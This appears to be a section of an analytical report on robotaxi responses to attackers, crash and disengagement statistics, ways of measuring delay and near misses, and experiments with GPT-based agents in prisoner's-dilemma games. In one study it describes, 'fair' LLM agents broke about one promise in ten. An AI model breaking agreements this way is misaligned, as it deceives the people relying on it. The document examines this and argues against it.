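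Remote staff can reassure passengers, call the police and judge a confusing scene better than software. Waymo says it typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds, but that is slow if somebody is breaking in through the window. Police take longer, and in Fulop's case they arrived shortly after the attack had ended. A passenger should still call them, but the car needs a plan for the minutes before they arrive.

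Koopman told Gazetteer SF that a random call-centre worker would probably take too long to understand the passenger's situation. He suggested a small team of crisis specialists who could take full control of the car, but said the industry isn't ready to answer the questions of responsibility this raises. At three serious incidents a week, the team could be small, though it would have to be on duty all the time. A remote driving link would also need strong protection against hackers.

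Getting help afterwards can also be frustrating. Waymo refused to give Watson its recording of the attack, saying he had no proper legal justification for the request. According to Barmann, police classified the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. The passenger then depends on a company whose interests may differ from theirs. Waymo could reasonably blur bystanders' faces, but a passenger who feared for their life should not need the company's cooperation for police to see the video.

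Recordings can also protect the company. In July 2024, Waymo reported that a cyclist reached out and touched a stationary car, backed up slightly, dropped the bicycle and then fell. The company said the contact may have been intentional.

### Letting the passenger out

Getting out exposes the passenger to the attacker and to traffic, so Waymo advised Moreno that riders should stay inside unless there was "an urgent need to exit". Fulop also thought running was unsafe because the man was trying to open the doors. In another San Francisco incident, women who got out of a Waymo while men were jumping on it were locked out.

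But a passenger in the Chinatown car would have had to leave at once because of the fire, despite the crowd. The doors should therefore always open from the inside, and the car should tell the passenger which side looks clear. It should also let them back in if they change their mind, as long as nobody else can follow. The passenger can often judge better than the software whether somebody outside is dangerous, but only if they know what the car is going to do.

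### Creeping forward

At 0.5 m/s, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 0.3 metres. A car moving that slowly can get through a crowd of distracted revellers, who step aside once they notice it moving. Creeping forward doesn't work on somebody who is blocking the car on purpose, because they know it will stop, and if it doesn't stop, it is using force against them.

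A driverless car that creeps towards an attacker could seriously hurt them, since even a small movement is dangerous if the person crouches, slips or climbs onto the bonnet. Bystanders who see a robot pushing into somebody may also join the attack. Waymo has not proposed creeping forward as a response in any of its published statements, and it probably shouldn't. Driving around the person may be acceptable if there is room.

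### Two people block the car at night

Suppose a robotaxi carrying one passenger stops for two people in an otherwise empty street. One stays in front of the car while the other walks to its side and strikes the passenger's window. The car's sensors are working and show 20 metres of empty road behind it.

Waiting was reasonable before the blow, because the two people might have been drunk or arguing and the agent lost only a few seconds. It should have used that time to alert remote staff and check its escape route, which somebody could quickly block by walking behind the car.

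After the blow, the agent should reverse. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the attackers break in and hurt the passenger if the agent stays, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is hurt if it reverses slowly. These figures are guesses, but staying would be the better choice only if reversing were more than 20 times as dangerous as assumed. That could happen if the rear sensors were covered or people were standing behind the vehicle.

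The agent also doesn't have to be sure that this is an attack before it reverses, because backing away does no harm if the two are only fooling about. Pushing forward, however, is acceptable only if several judgements about the people in front are all correct.

The car should keep its wheels straight as it starts to reverse, since steering would swing its front end towards the person at the window. At 1 m/s it can stop in about 0.6 metres if somebody stumbles. It should sound a warning as it starts to move rather than make a long announcement beforehand, which would give the attackers time to get behind it.

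The car can speed up to 3 m/s once it is clear of both people. With gentle acceleration, it will cover the 20 metres in about 9 seconds. Somebody following at walking pace will be around 8 metres away by then, which leaves the car nearly six seconds to start turning round. Somebody running at 5 m/s will keep up easily. Reversing therefore won't shake off a determined pursuer, but it might discourage one, and a moving window is harder to hit repeatedly in the same spot. If the car gets away, it should take the passenger somewhere busy and well lit before it stops.

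On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, the agent is stuck if one attacker goes behind the car while the other stays in front. It has no better option than to stop moving, and it should keep the doors locked, sound the horn and get a person on the line.

When the SUV that reversed into a Waymo pulled forward between the two impacts, the Waymo may have had a moment to back away. But drivers generally have to stay at the scene of a crash, and moving after a collision is dangerous if somebody could be under the car. Backing up a few metres and stopping again might have satisfied both concerns, if the road behind was clear.

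### People who are fleeing or need help

Somebody who hits the car's window may be begging to get in. If there is a fire or a shooting further up the road, many people may run towards the car, and some will bump into it or bang on it as they pass. The agent can check whether people keep moving past the car and glancing back the way they came, and whether other cars are turning round.

When a crowd is running toward a self-driving car from something ahead, reversing is dangerous because the road behind will soon be full of people. The agent should stay still until the crowd thins, then leave in the direction people are running, at no more than their pace. If it can't leave, it should tell the passenger that there may be danger ahead and let them decide whether to get out. The passenger should also decide whether to let a stranger in. Waymo says it can quickly route the rest of its fleet away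 from an unplanned road closure, and a crowd suddenly running from something would be a good reason to do the same.

A person in front of the car may also be ill or injured. If the agent was tracking two people and can now see only one, it should not move, because the other might be under the car. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

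Staying still can also be the wrong response. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stopped on it. The car stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it. His foot was not broken. A trained person who could see him, or hear him through the car's microphones, might have freed him much sooner by moving the car a short distance.

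If the agent can see the person lying in the road, it should call an ambulance and keep its hazard lights on. A stationary car with flashing lights can shield the person from traffic, which is a reason not to back away even when there is space.

California requires companies to plan for some of this. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists what a safety plan must cover, including how the company will respond to "hostile individuals". In May 2026, the regulator's staff asked Waymo for more detail about unaccompanied minors and major disruptions, but not about hostile individuals. They approved the plan in August, a few weeks after Watson's story appeared. Next time, they could ask under what conditions a car will drive away from an attacker, because under the current plan passengers only learn this during an attack.

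### What service robots can teach

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) reports observations of a humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Children persistently blocked its path, some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. Asking them politely to move often didn't help.

The researchers used their observations to estimate the risk of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how many people were nearby, and whether those people were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, a rough way to tell adults from children. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a busier area or a taller person, typically a parent. A simulation of pedestrians helped it choose where to go. The method reduced abuse in a test in the shopping centre.

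The robot succeeded because it left before the children had surrounded it. Avoidance is also the first means of protection in Waymo's safety plan, which includes sending fewer cars near a parade, for example. This would have helped in Chinatown, where the celebrations were expected, but it probably wouldn't have helped Fulop or Watson, who each met one or two people on an ordinary night. Avoidance can also be unfair. A shopping-centre robot does little harm by avoiding short people, but a company that avoids whole neighbourhoods because of a few attacks would deprive everybody who lives there of the service.

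Making a robot seem more human might not protect it. *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 23 children who had mistreated a robot. Most described it as human-like, and about half thought it could perceive what they were doing to it. Some were curious about how it would react, and others enjoyed mistreating it.

Bystanders may be easier to influence. *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment* (Connolly et al., 2020) describes a laboratory study in which an actor abused a robot in front of 30 participants. People were more likely to step in when other robots nearby appeared sad than when those robots ignored the abuse. The study was small, and stepping between two violent men and a car is much riskier than defending a toy-sized robot.

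Delivery robots are small and slow and carry no passengers, so they are less likely to hurt anyone and can safely stop and wait. Their cameras can also help the police afterwards. In Los Angeles, Serve Robotics gave police a recording of an attempt to steal one of its robots, which led to two convictions, 404 Media reported in 2023.

Most people who interact with delivery robots don't mean any harm. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) used video recordings of the robots and found that passers-by mostly ignored them or quietly made room. When robots got stuck in the snow in Tallinn, Estonia, people pushed them free (Dobrosovestnova and colleagues, *With a Little Help of Humans*, 2022). A robot that sounded an alarm whenever somebody grabbed it would scare these helpers away. It should wait a moment to see whether the person is pushing it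 out of the snow or carrying it off.

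## Judging driving behaviour from deployment reports

A company that makes its cars more assertive needs to find out whether they now crash more often, delay people less or frighten more pedestrians. Regulators and other road users have reason to want to know this too. Public records in the United States cover crashes fairly well but include very little about delays or frightened pedestrians.

| Record | What it covers | What it leaves out |
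|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | Takeovers during testing, with a cause for each and the miles driven | Commercial service and routine takeovers |
| California collision reports | Crashes during testing, however minor | Crashes in commercial service, under the rules before April 2026 |
| Federal crash reports, since 2021 | Crashes with the automated system in use shortly beforehand | Miles driven, near misses and, since June 2025, many light knocks from other vehicles |
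| Companies' own mileage data | Driverless miles by city, which Waymo publishes voluntarily | Most other companies' miles |

California's collision reports can leave out serious crashes. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, went through Waymo's filings for 2024 and 2025 and found reports of its cars hitting a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner, but none of a six-car pile-up in January 2025 that involved a Waymo and killed a man and his dog. Waymo said that it only had to report collisions during testing, and that most of its driving in the state is commercial service.

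California has since closed this gap. Rules adopted in April 2026 require companies to report crashes whatever permit they hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must do so even if the federal government stops collecting such reports.

The federal rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), require a company to report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The company must report within five days if the crash killed somebody, sent somebody to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist being hit, set off an airbag or left a vehicle in need of a tow. A crash can count even if the automated car touches nothing, for example when its braking contributes to a collision between two other vehicles.

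For less serious crashes, the company reports monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it has to report only if its car was the only vehicle involved or hit the other vehicle. Since June 2025, the reports have therefore left out crashes in which its car is hit lightly from behind, the kind people most associate with hesitant self-driving cars.

A change in reporting rules can look like an improvement in driving. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes. In 60 of them, another vehicle hits the fleet's vehicle from behind, and 20 of those 60 cause less than $1,000 in damage. Under the old rule, 60 percent of the reported crashes are hits from behind. The new rule excludes the 20 low-damage crashes, so the share falls to 40 out of 80, or 50 percent, although nobody has driven any differently.

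NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to disclose their mileage or fleet size, so the number of reports can't show whose vehicles crash more often. Companies may also ask to keep their crash descriptions confidential. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to this because researchers need the descriptions to understand how crashes happened. Tesla withholds its descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether its robotaxis were too timid, too bold or unlucky.

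### Blaming the other driver

Disengagement reports used to attract the most attention, partly because the public had almost no other data. They also seem relevant to rule-breaking, because Waymo gave a cause for each disengagement, and one of the causes was "a recklessly behaving road user". The 2016 figures below come from Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) and the 2017 figures from The Robot Report (2018). Each reporting year ends in November.

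| Cause given by Waymo | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Software discrepancy | 51 | 9 |
| Unwanted manoeuvre by the car | 30 | 19 |
| Perception discrepancy | 20 | 16 |
| Recklessly behaving road user | 10 | 1 |
| Incorrect prediction of other people's behaviour | 6 | 5 |
| Hardware discrepancy | 0 | 13 |
| Weather, roadworks, debris or emergency vehicles | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **124** | **63** |
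| **Miles driven in California** | **635,868** | **352,545** |

At the 2016 rate, Waymo would have recorded five or six cases involving reckless drivers in 2017. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of the drop, so we can't conclude from it that reckless drivers had almost disappeared or that Waymo's cars had learned to cope with them.

The categories also overlap. Suppose the software expects another driver to stop at a red light, the driver runs it, and the test driver brakes. Waymo could attribute the disengagement to a reckless road user, an incorrect prediction or, if its car was about to pull out, an unwanted manoeuvre. The Robot Report treated the other 62 cases in 2017 as technology failures, but some of them may have begun with somebody else's misconduct. Cruise, which tested mostly in San Francisco, reported 105 disengagements that year and often blamed another "road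 user behaving poorly". This may be because its cars met worse drivers or because its staff were quicker to blame them.

Companies also left most takeovers out of their reports. Waymo wrote in 2016 that its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, and that it considered the vast majority of these routine. One of the reasons it gave for taking over was "smoothing traffic flow". If a car got stuck at a four-way stop, as Google's did in 2009, a test driver might well take over to get traffic moving, and Waymo would probably not have had to report it. The reports could therefore miss cases in which a car was too timid.

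To decide which takeovers mattered for safety, Waymo replayed them in a simulator and predicted what would have happened if the test driver had done nothing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, the company calculated that nine of its disengagements in 2016 would otherwise have ended in a collision, down from 13 in 2015. These counts depend on how the simulated people behave. If someone is pushing in front of the car, whether the simulation ends in a crash may depend on whether that person gives way at the last moment.

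The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* lists 174 disengagements for Waymo, or one every 19,234 miles. Zoox had 20, or one every 60,682 miles, and Nuro had 244, or one every 646 miles.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) states that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", so these figures don't establish that Zoox is three times as reliable as Waymo or more than 90 times as reliable as Nuro. A company that tries new software on difficult streets will have more disengagements than one that repeats familiar routes. Comparing one company's figures across years is also risky. The Robot Report gave Zoox's figure for 2023 as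 177,602 miles, almost three times the latest one. Cruise reported no disengagements for 2023, the year in which one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

California's new rules abolish disengagement reports. This removes little information about encounters with aggressive road users, because nobody could tell from the reports how often these happened or how well the cars responded.

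### Seventy-eight serious crashes

Crash reports are more useful because most of them describe what happened. Understanding AI reviewed the reports Waymo filed with NHTSA between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026, when its cars probably drove more than 100 million miles. The review focused on 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
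|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Somebody crashed into a moving Waymo, not from behind | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo, but it was connected with the crash | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 hits from behind, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a traffic light. It was moving in 13, yielding in six and had stopped for a passenger in four. In the remaining one, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles. Apart from these 48, there were 12 hits on a stopped Waymo and 12 on a moving one. Those on a stopped Waymo include the SUV that reversed into one twice, apparently on purpose. Of those on a moving Waymo, four involved a vehicle that crossed into its lane from the opposite direction and three involved a driver who turned left across its path.

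Most of these crashes have little to do with how assertive the Waymo was. A driver who hit a Waymo waiting at a red light would presumably have hit a human-driven car in the same place.

The review found that the mistakes Waymo's cars made were "almost always mistakes of excessive caution". In the most dramatic case, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that the company had not cleared for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres beyond the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it in the next two minutes. Then an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

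In three of the four cases of mixed or unclear fault, the review considers the Waymo too cautious. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk for a cyclist who was riding through a red light, and the cyclist ran into its side. The collision might not have happened if the car had kept going. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes because of a dog, and another car hit it from behind. In Scottsdale, a Waymo stayed on a teenager's foot for eight minutes. In the fourth case, the collision with the schoolgirl in Santa Monica, the complaint was that the car had not been cautious enough.

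"Excessive caution" is a fair description of the pattern, but it covers faults that need different fixes. The car on the freeway needed a better way to leave a road it couldn't drive on, and taking its turn more confidently at four-way stops would not have helped. The car in Scottsdale needed a person who could tell it to move. Only the Palo Alto case looks much like deference, and even there a designer might hesitate to teach a car to drive on when a cyclist is coming.

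The method is also more likely to find a car stopping in a bad place than one cutting in front of a pedestrian. The stopped car can be hit for as long as it stays there, but the other is gone a second later, and if the pedestrian jumps back, there is no crash to report. Waymo itself wrote the descriptions the review relied on, although it had good reason to be accurate, since NHTSA can investigate and fine a company that misreports.

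Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* used the same approach on 45 crashes from the previous six months. In 26 of them (58 percent), another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, compared with 62 percent in the later review. With so few crashes, the margin of error on that difference is about 18 percentage points either way, so we can't tell from the two reviews whether such crashes became more or less common as the cars grew more assertive.

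### Whether cautious cars get hit from behind

People suspect that timid driving by automated cars leads to rear-end collisions, mainly because these make up a large share of the cars' crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of California's reports from September 2014 to March 2017, which found that in most crashes the automated car was hit from behind, usually when it was barely moving or had stopped. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), 191 of the 322 crashes (59 percent) were rear-end collisions.

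The proportion of a car's crashes in which it is hit from behind can rise even as its crashes become rarer. A car that never hit anything would be blameless in every crash it had, and a large share of those crashes would be hits from behind. To find out whether caution attracts collisions, one has to compare the car's collisions per mile with the rate for human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did this in July 2026. The main difficulty was that companies report almost everything, whereas around half of all crashes between human drivers never reach the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes with the automation switched off and incidents that weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining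 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, so counting all 736 would have made the cars look more than four times as dangerous.

That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. The judgement about what people report is subjective, but even if the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the rate would still have been 36 percent lower. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 4 percent higher.

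*Rise of the machines* counts rear-end collisions separately for the striking car and the struck car. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. This is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, that cautious cars get rear-ended more than ordinary ones.

Waymo's published figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of each city. The results for crashes that injured somebody include the following.

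| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

Waymo had far fewer front-to-rear crashes than expected for human drivers, but they made up almost half of its crashes, compared with about a sixth of the expected human total. The same record can therefore support both "mostly rear-end crashes" and "fewer rear-end crashes".

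However, the 48 percent reduction overstates how well Waymo's cars avoid being hit. When one human driver rear-ends another, Waymo's benchmark counts both vehicles, so roughly half of the expected 169, or about 85, would be the vehicle in front. Waymo's cars seldom run into anybody. If nearly all of their 88 cases were hits from behind, they were hit about as often as human drivers would have been.

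This is only a rough estimate. Waymo must report every alleged injury, including a passenger's sore neck, while its benchmark relies on a national estimate of how many injuries people don't report. That could make the cars look worse than they are. Still, the estimate is less favourable than the IIHS result, which covers a different period and includes crashes without injuries. Together, the two results suggest that other vehicles rear-end Waymos about as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, or somewhat less often.

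Hesitant driving may still cause some of these collisions. Distracted human drivers sometimes brake late and get hit from behind because they stopped abruptly. An attentive car that brakes smoothly should avoid many of those crashes, but it might lose part of that benefit by stopping where nobody expects it to. A comparison with average human drivers shows only the net effect of the two.

### Objections to Waymo's safety figures

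By Waymo's count, its cars have had 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Many researchers were not persuaded by earlier versions of these figures. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects their objections, some of which are stronger than others.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided miles by deaths. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either, whereas Americans drive around 80 million miles for each death. But at the American rate one would expect 1.6 deaths over that distance, which is too close to two to show a difference. The method also counts a death against every vehicle in a crash, so one man's death in the six-car crash in San Francisco would count against all six.

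Koopman's point that it is too early to judge fatal crashes is much stronger, and Waymo accepts it. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will require about 2 billion miles of driving.

Koopman also noted that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for around half of their miles in California, which must lower the injury figures somewhat. But airbags go off in empty cars too, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82 percent, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

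Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeway driving by humans, so it is fair for city streets. But it doesn't show how safely the cars drive on freeways, where they recently had trouble with construction zones. Liu also wanted an unbiased analysis by someone outside the company. The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, largely provides one, although it too relies on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions.

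Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser at George Mason University, reached a much less favourable result. She told The Frisc that driverless cars in California crashed about as often as ride-share drivers, who crash six times as often as other people. Her analysis combined Waymo with Cruise and Zoox and ended in November 2023. It is a good reason not to apply Waymo's record to the whole industry, but it is weak evidence about Waymo's cars today.

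Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so that its counts match police records. This omission is less obvious but matters more for judging caution. The pickup truck that fell from Highway 101 never touched the Waymo blocking the lane, so that crash would not count even if Waymo included freeways. A collision between two drivers trying to get round a stalled robotaxi on a city street would not count either. Police records also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched, but a robotaxi may stop in a traffic lane because it has reached the edge of its mapped area, which people rarely do. In March 2026 a Waymo in Miami reportedly stopped for this reason on a highway ramp and stayed there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it.

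### Whether assertiveness changed the risk

None of these studies can show what happened when Waymo made its cars more assertive. The IIHS data end in 2024, before people in San Francisco noticed the change. Waymo's figures combine all versions of its software since driverless service began. Koopman has suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. This would make such changes visible but leave fewer miles for judging each version.

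Two of Waymo's cumulative data releases allow a crude before-and-after comparison. Up to June 2025, its cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 96 million miles, or 0.35 per million. A year later the total was 79, so the cars had 45 more in about 175 million miles, or 0.26 per million. The rate fell in the year when the new driving style became widespread.

This is mildly reassuring, since a large increase in serious crashes would probably have shown up, but it doesn't show that assertiveness made the cars safer. A fall of this size could be due to chance. Waymo also entered new areas and improved other parts of its software, and it sometimes revises its counting method. The company may have changed the driving style gradually too, so June 2025 is only a convenient dividing line.

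Waiting for enough crashes to compare two versions of Waymo's software would take more than ten years. Waymo's cars have a front-to-rear crash with an injury about once every 3 million miles. A good chance of detecting a 20 percent change in that rate would require about 350 such crashes with the old software, or about 1.1 billion miles with each version. The fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and at that pace Waymo would have replaced both versions long before the comparison ended.

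Comparing two versions on a type of conflict that happens once every 1,000 miles would take only about 350,000 miles with each version, which the fleet covers in little more than a day. This is the main practical argument for measuring near misses.

### What official records miss about delay

Crash records do not show how much of other people's time a car wastes. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly paper. Those stops add up to at least 53 hours, not counting the time lost by anyone stuck behind the cars. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

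Under the new rules, California will collect reports of "vehicle immobilizations", including how long each stop lasted and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. This is an improvement, because the DMV used to learn of such stops from social media and the news. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A Waymo that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then continues by itself doesn't count. Many of the stops during the power cut might not have counted either, since the cars eventually completed their trips. A car that merely lets six others go ahead of it at a four-way stop wouldn't count.

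The state also wants reports of hard braking, which it defines as losing at least 3 m/s while slowing at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer. Companies must name the kind of object that made the car brake, so these reports could reveal cars that brake for things that aren't there. However, the reports cover only testing on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Most encounters with pedestrians happen on slower streets, and most of Waymo's encounters with them happen in commercial service.

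The public depends on complaints to learn about close calls. The CNN investigation that Maxwell summarised found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos, including near collisions with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Both can be true, and nobody knows how many close calls went unreported or how many would have happened with human drivers on the same streets. A bill in Arizona would have required companies to report near misses, but it failed to advance.

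### Measuring delay and near misses

Researchers who study traffic conflicts already have suitable measures. One is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car passes through 1 second later, the margin is 1 second. For a driver coming up behind, a better measure is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 10 metres behind a Waymo and closing at 5 m/s has 2 seconds to react.

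Margins should be read alongside the car's speed, because a one-second margin is uncomfortable at 30 mph but may be harmless at 1 mph, when the car can stop almost at once. Speeds and distances would not reveal a fright like Marc Schreiber's, so observers should also count how often people stop, step back or start to run.

Delay is easier to measure. A camera at a four-way stop can record the order in which cars arrive and leave. Suppose a robotaxi has three cars waiting behind it, and two drivers who arrived after it go first, taking 4 seconds each. The robotaxi and the three cars behind it each lose 8 seconds, for a total of 32. The recording would also measure exploitation, because it shows how often other drivers took the robotaxi's turn.

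Waymo could collect most of this without new equipment, because its cars already track everybody around them. The best test would randomly assign cars the old or new driving style, in the same districts and at the same hours. Any difference in delay or close calls would then be due to the style rather than the city or the weather. Both styles would have to meet the same safety limits, and Waymo should stop the test if either style clearly frightened or endangered more people than the other.

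Somebody outside the company should check the results, preferably with fixed cameras at some of the same junctions. The cameras would also record human drivers, and a robotaxi's rate of one close call every 1,000 miles is hard to judge without knowing how often people cause them. They would keep recording after the robotaxi had left, so they could show whether a driver it delayed then sped to make up time.

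Researchers would still have to show that the near misses they count correlate with real crashes, since some may not. An assertive car might pass close to pedestrians at walking pace more often but be hit from behind less often. Adding the two together would hide a change that pedestrians and drivers would judge very differently. Reporting them separately, alongside the delay, would let a city decide how many close passes it is prepared to accept for shorter queues.

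## Conversational agents that face hard bargaining, deceit and abuse

Like drivers who edge over the stop line, customers who ask a shop's AI agent for an undeserved discount have reason to keep doing it if the agent always gives in. But an agent that never gives in will turn away people with a fair complaint. The trade-off between deference and assertiveness therefore exists in conversation as well as on the road, though the consequences are different.

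A customer who invents a sad story for a conversational agent risks less than a driver who cuts in front of another car. The driver risks at least a dented bumper, while the customer risks only a polite refusal and can try again. If an agent gives in to 2 percent of unjustified requests, someone who asks 35 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Refusing is also safer for a conversational agent than for a self-driving car. A car that won't move may block a junction or leave its passenger trapped, but an agent that declines to give a discount usually leaves the customer no worse off. Conversational agents can therefore be firmer than cars, except with people who are owed something or are in distress. They also have to be careful about what they say. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about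 fares.

### Agents that make promises

The AI partners in the games by Karpus and colleagues were silent, so they couldn't make promises or appeal to fairness. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* tested agents that could. Its 1,152 participants, students at five Chinese universities, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round. If both players cooperated, each got 70 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10, so defecting earned a player more whatever the other did. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other.

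The agents ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and differed only in a short description of their character. The cooperative agent was described as caring about both players' payoffs, and the selfish agent as caring only about its own. The fair agent was described as caring about fairness and the other player, but putting itself somewhat first. Half of the participants knew whether they were playing with humans or machines, and the following results come from that half.

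| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the participant broke | Agreements the partner broke | Participants' cooperation, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 45% | 45% | – |
| Fair agent | 88% | 57% | 10% | 4 points lower |
| Cooperative agent | 81% | 68% | 0% | 17 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 80% | 79% | 72% | 27 points lower |

The 4-point difference between fair agents and humans was not statistically significant. The cooperative agents kept every promise, but people broke more than two thirds of their agreements with these agents.

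The researchers think the fair agents did best because they resembled people who cooperate but stop when others don't. Experts who read the agents' reasoning thought the agents broke promises mainly out of fear of a bad outcome or of getting less than the other player. Participants who played with fair agents expected more cooperation from other participants, and this expectation was the best predictor of their own cooperation.

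People defected less against the fair agents even though they had slightly more to gain by defecting, so money doesn't explain the result. Defecting gains 10 points against a partner who is certain to cooperate. Against a partner who breaks one agreement in ten, it gains 12 on average, because it also protects the player from getting only 10 points if that partner breaks the agreement.

The researchers don't discuss the possibility that some of the fair agents' advantage may come from differences between the students. Among participants who knew what they were playing with, those with fair agents were in Xi'an and everybody else was in Kunming. Among participants who did not know, the fair agents' advantage over cooperative agents was only 4 points, which could easily be chance, and those two groups also came from different cities.

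A company would be unwise to rely on this evidence to build an agent that breaks one promise in ten. The agent could be about as firm while staying honest if it said in advance that it would cooperate only with people who also cooperate.

### Playing against the same chatbot again

People often deal with the same shop or supplier many times, which gives them a reason to behave well. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British universities play seven prisoner's dilemma games, each against a single partner. After every round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 7 points, but if the partner then defected for the rest of the game, the player lost 13 points in each later round. An average of four more rounds followed, so the average loss would be 52 points.

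Of the 234 participants, 180 knowingly played with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Of these 180, 54 could not chat with it, 72 chatted with it once before each game, and 54 chatted with it before every round. The other 54 participants played each other and also chatted before every round. The table shows how often both partners cooperated.

| Partner and chat | First three games | Last three games | All seven games |
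|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no chat | 34% | 52% | 45% |
| Chatbot, one chat per game | 79% | 83% | 81% |
| Chatbot, chat every round | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Human, chat every round | 65% | 70% | 69% |

Without chat, cooperation started low and rose with experience. A single chat made cooperation high from the start, and further chats added almost nothing. If we count only the participants' own choices, one chat raised cooperation from 49 to 84 percent.

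The table exaggerates people's preference for the chatbot, because the chatbot's own steady cooperation raises the joint figure. Participants cooperated only about 8 percentage points more with the chatbot than with another person, and in the last three games the difference was no longer statistically significant. The groups also played in different cities, with the human pairs and the group without chat in Birmingham and the other two groups in Lancaster. Human pairs had 40 seconds to chat, while people who talked to the chatbot every round had 120. These differences could plausibly explain a gap of 8 points but are unlikely to explain one of 35 points.

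The chatbot nearly always began by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first. In the games without chat, the chatbot almost always punished a defection, and the punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average.

The chatbot was less consistent when it could talk every round. Anwar and Georgalos write that participants carried out only half of their threats to punish. But their figures imply that people made only about 14 of some 560 threats in those games, so the finding must mostly describe the chatbot. Cooperation still stayed high, perhaps because few people tested the threats.

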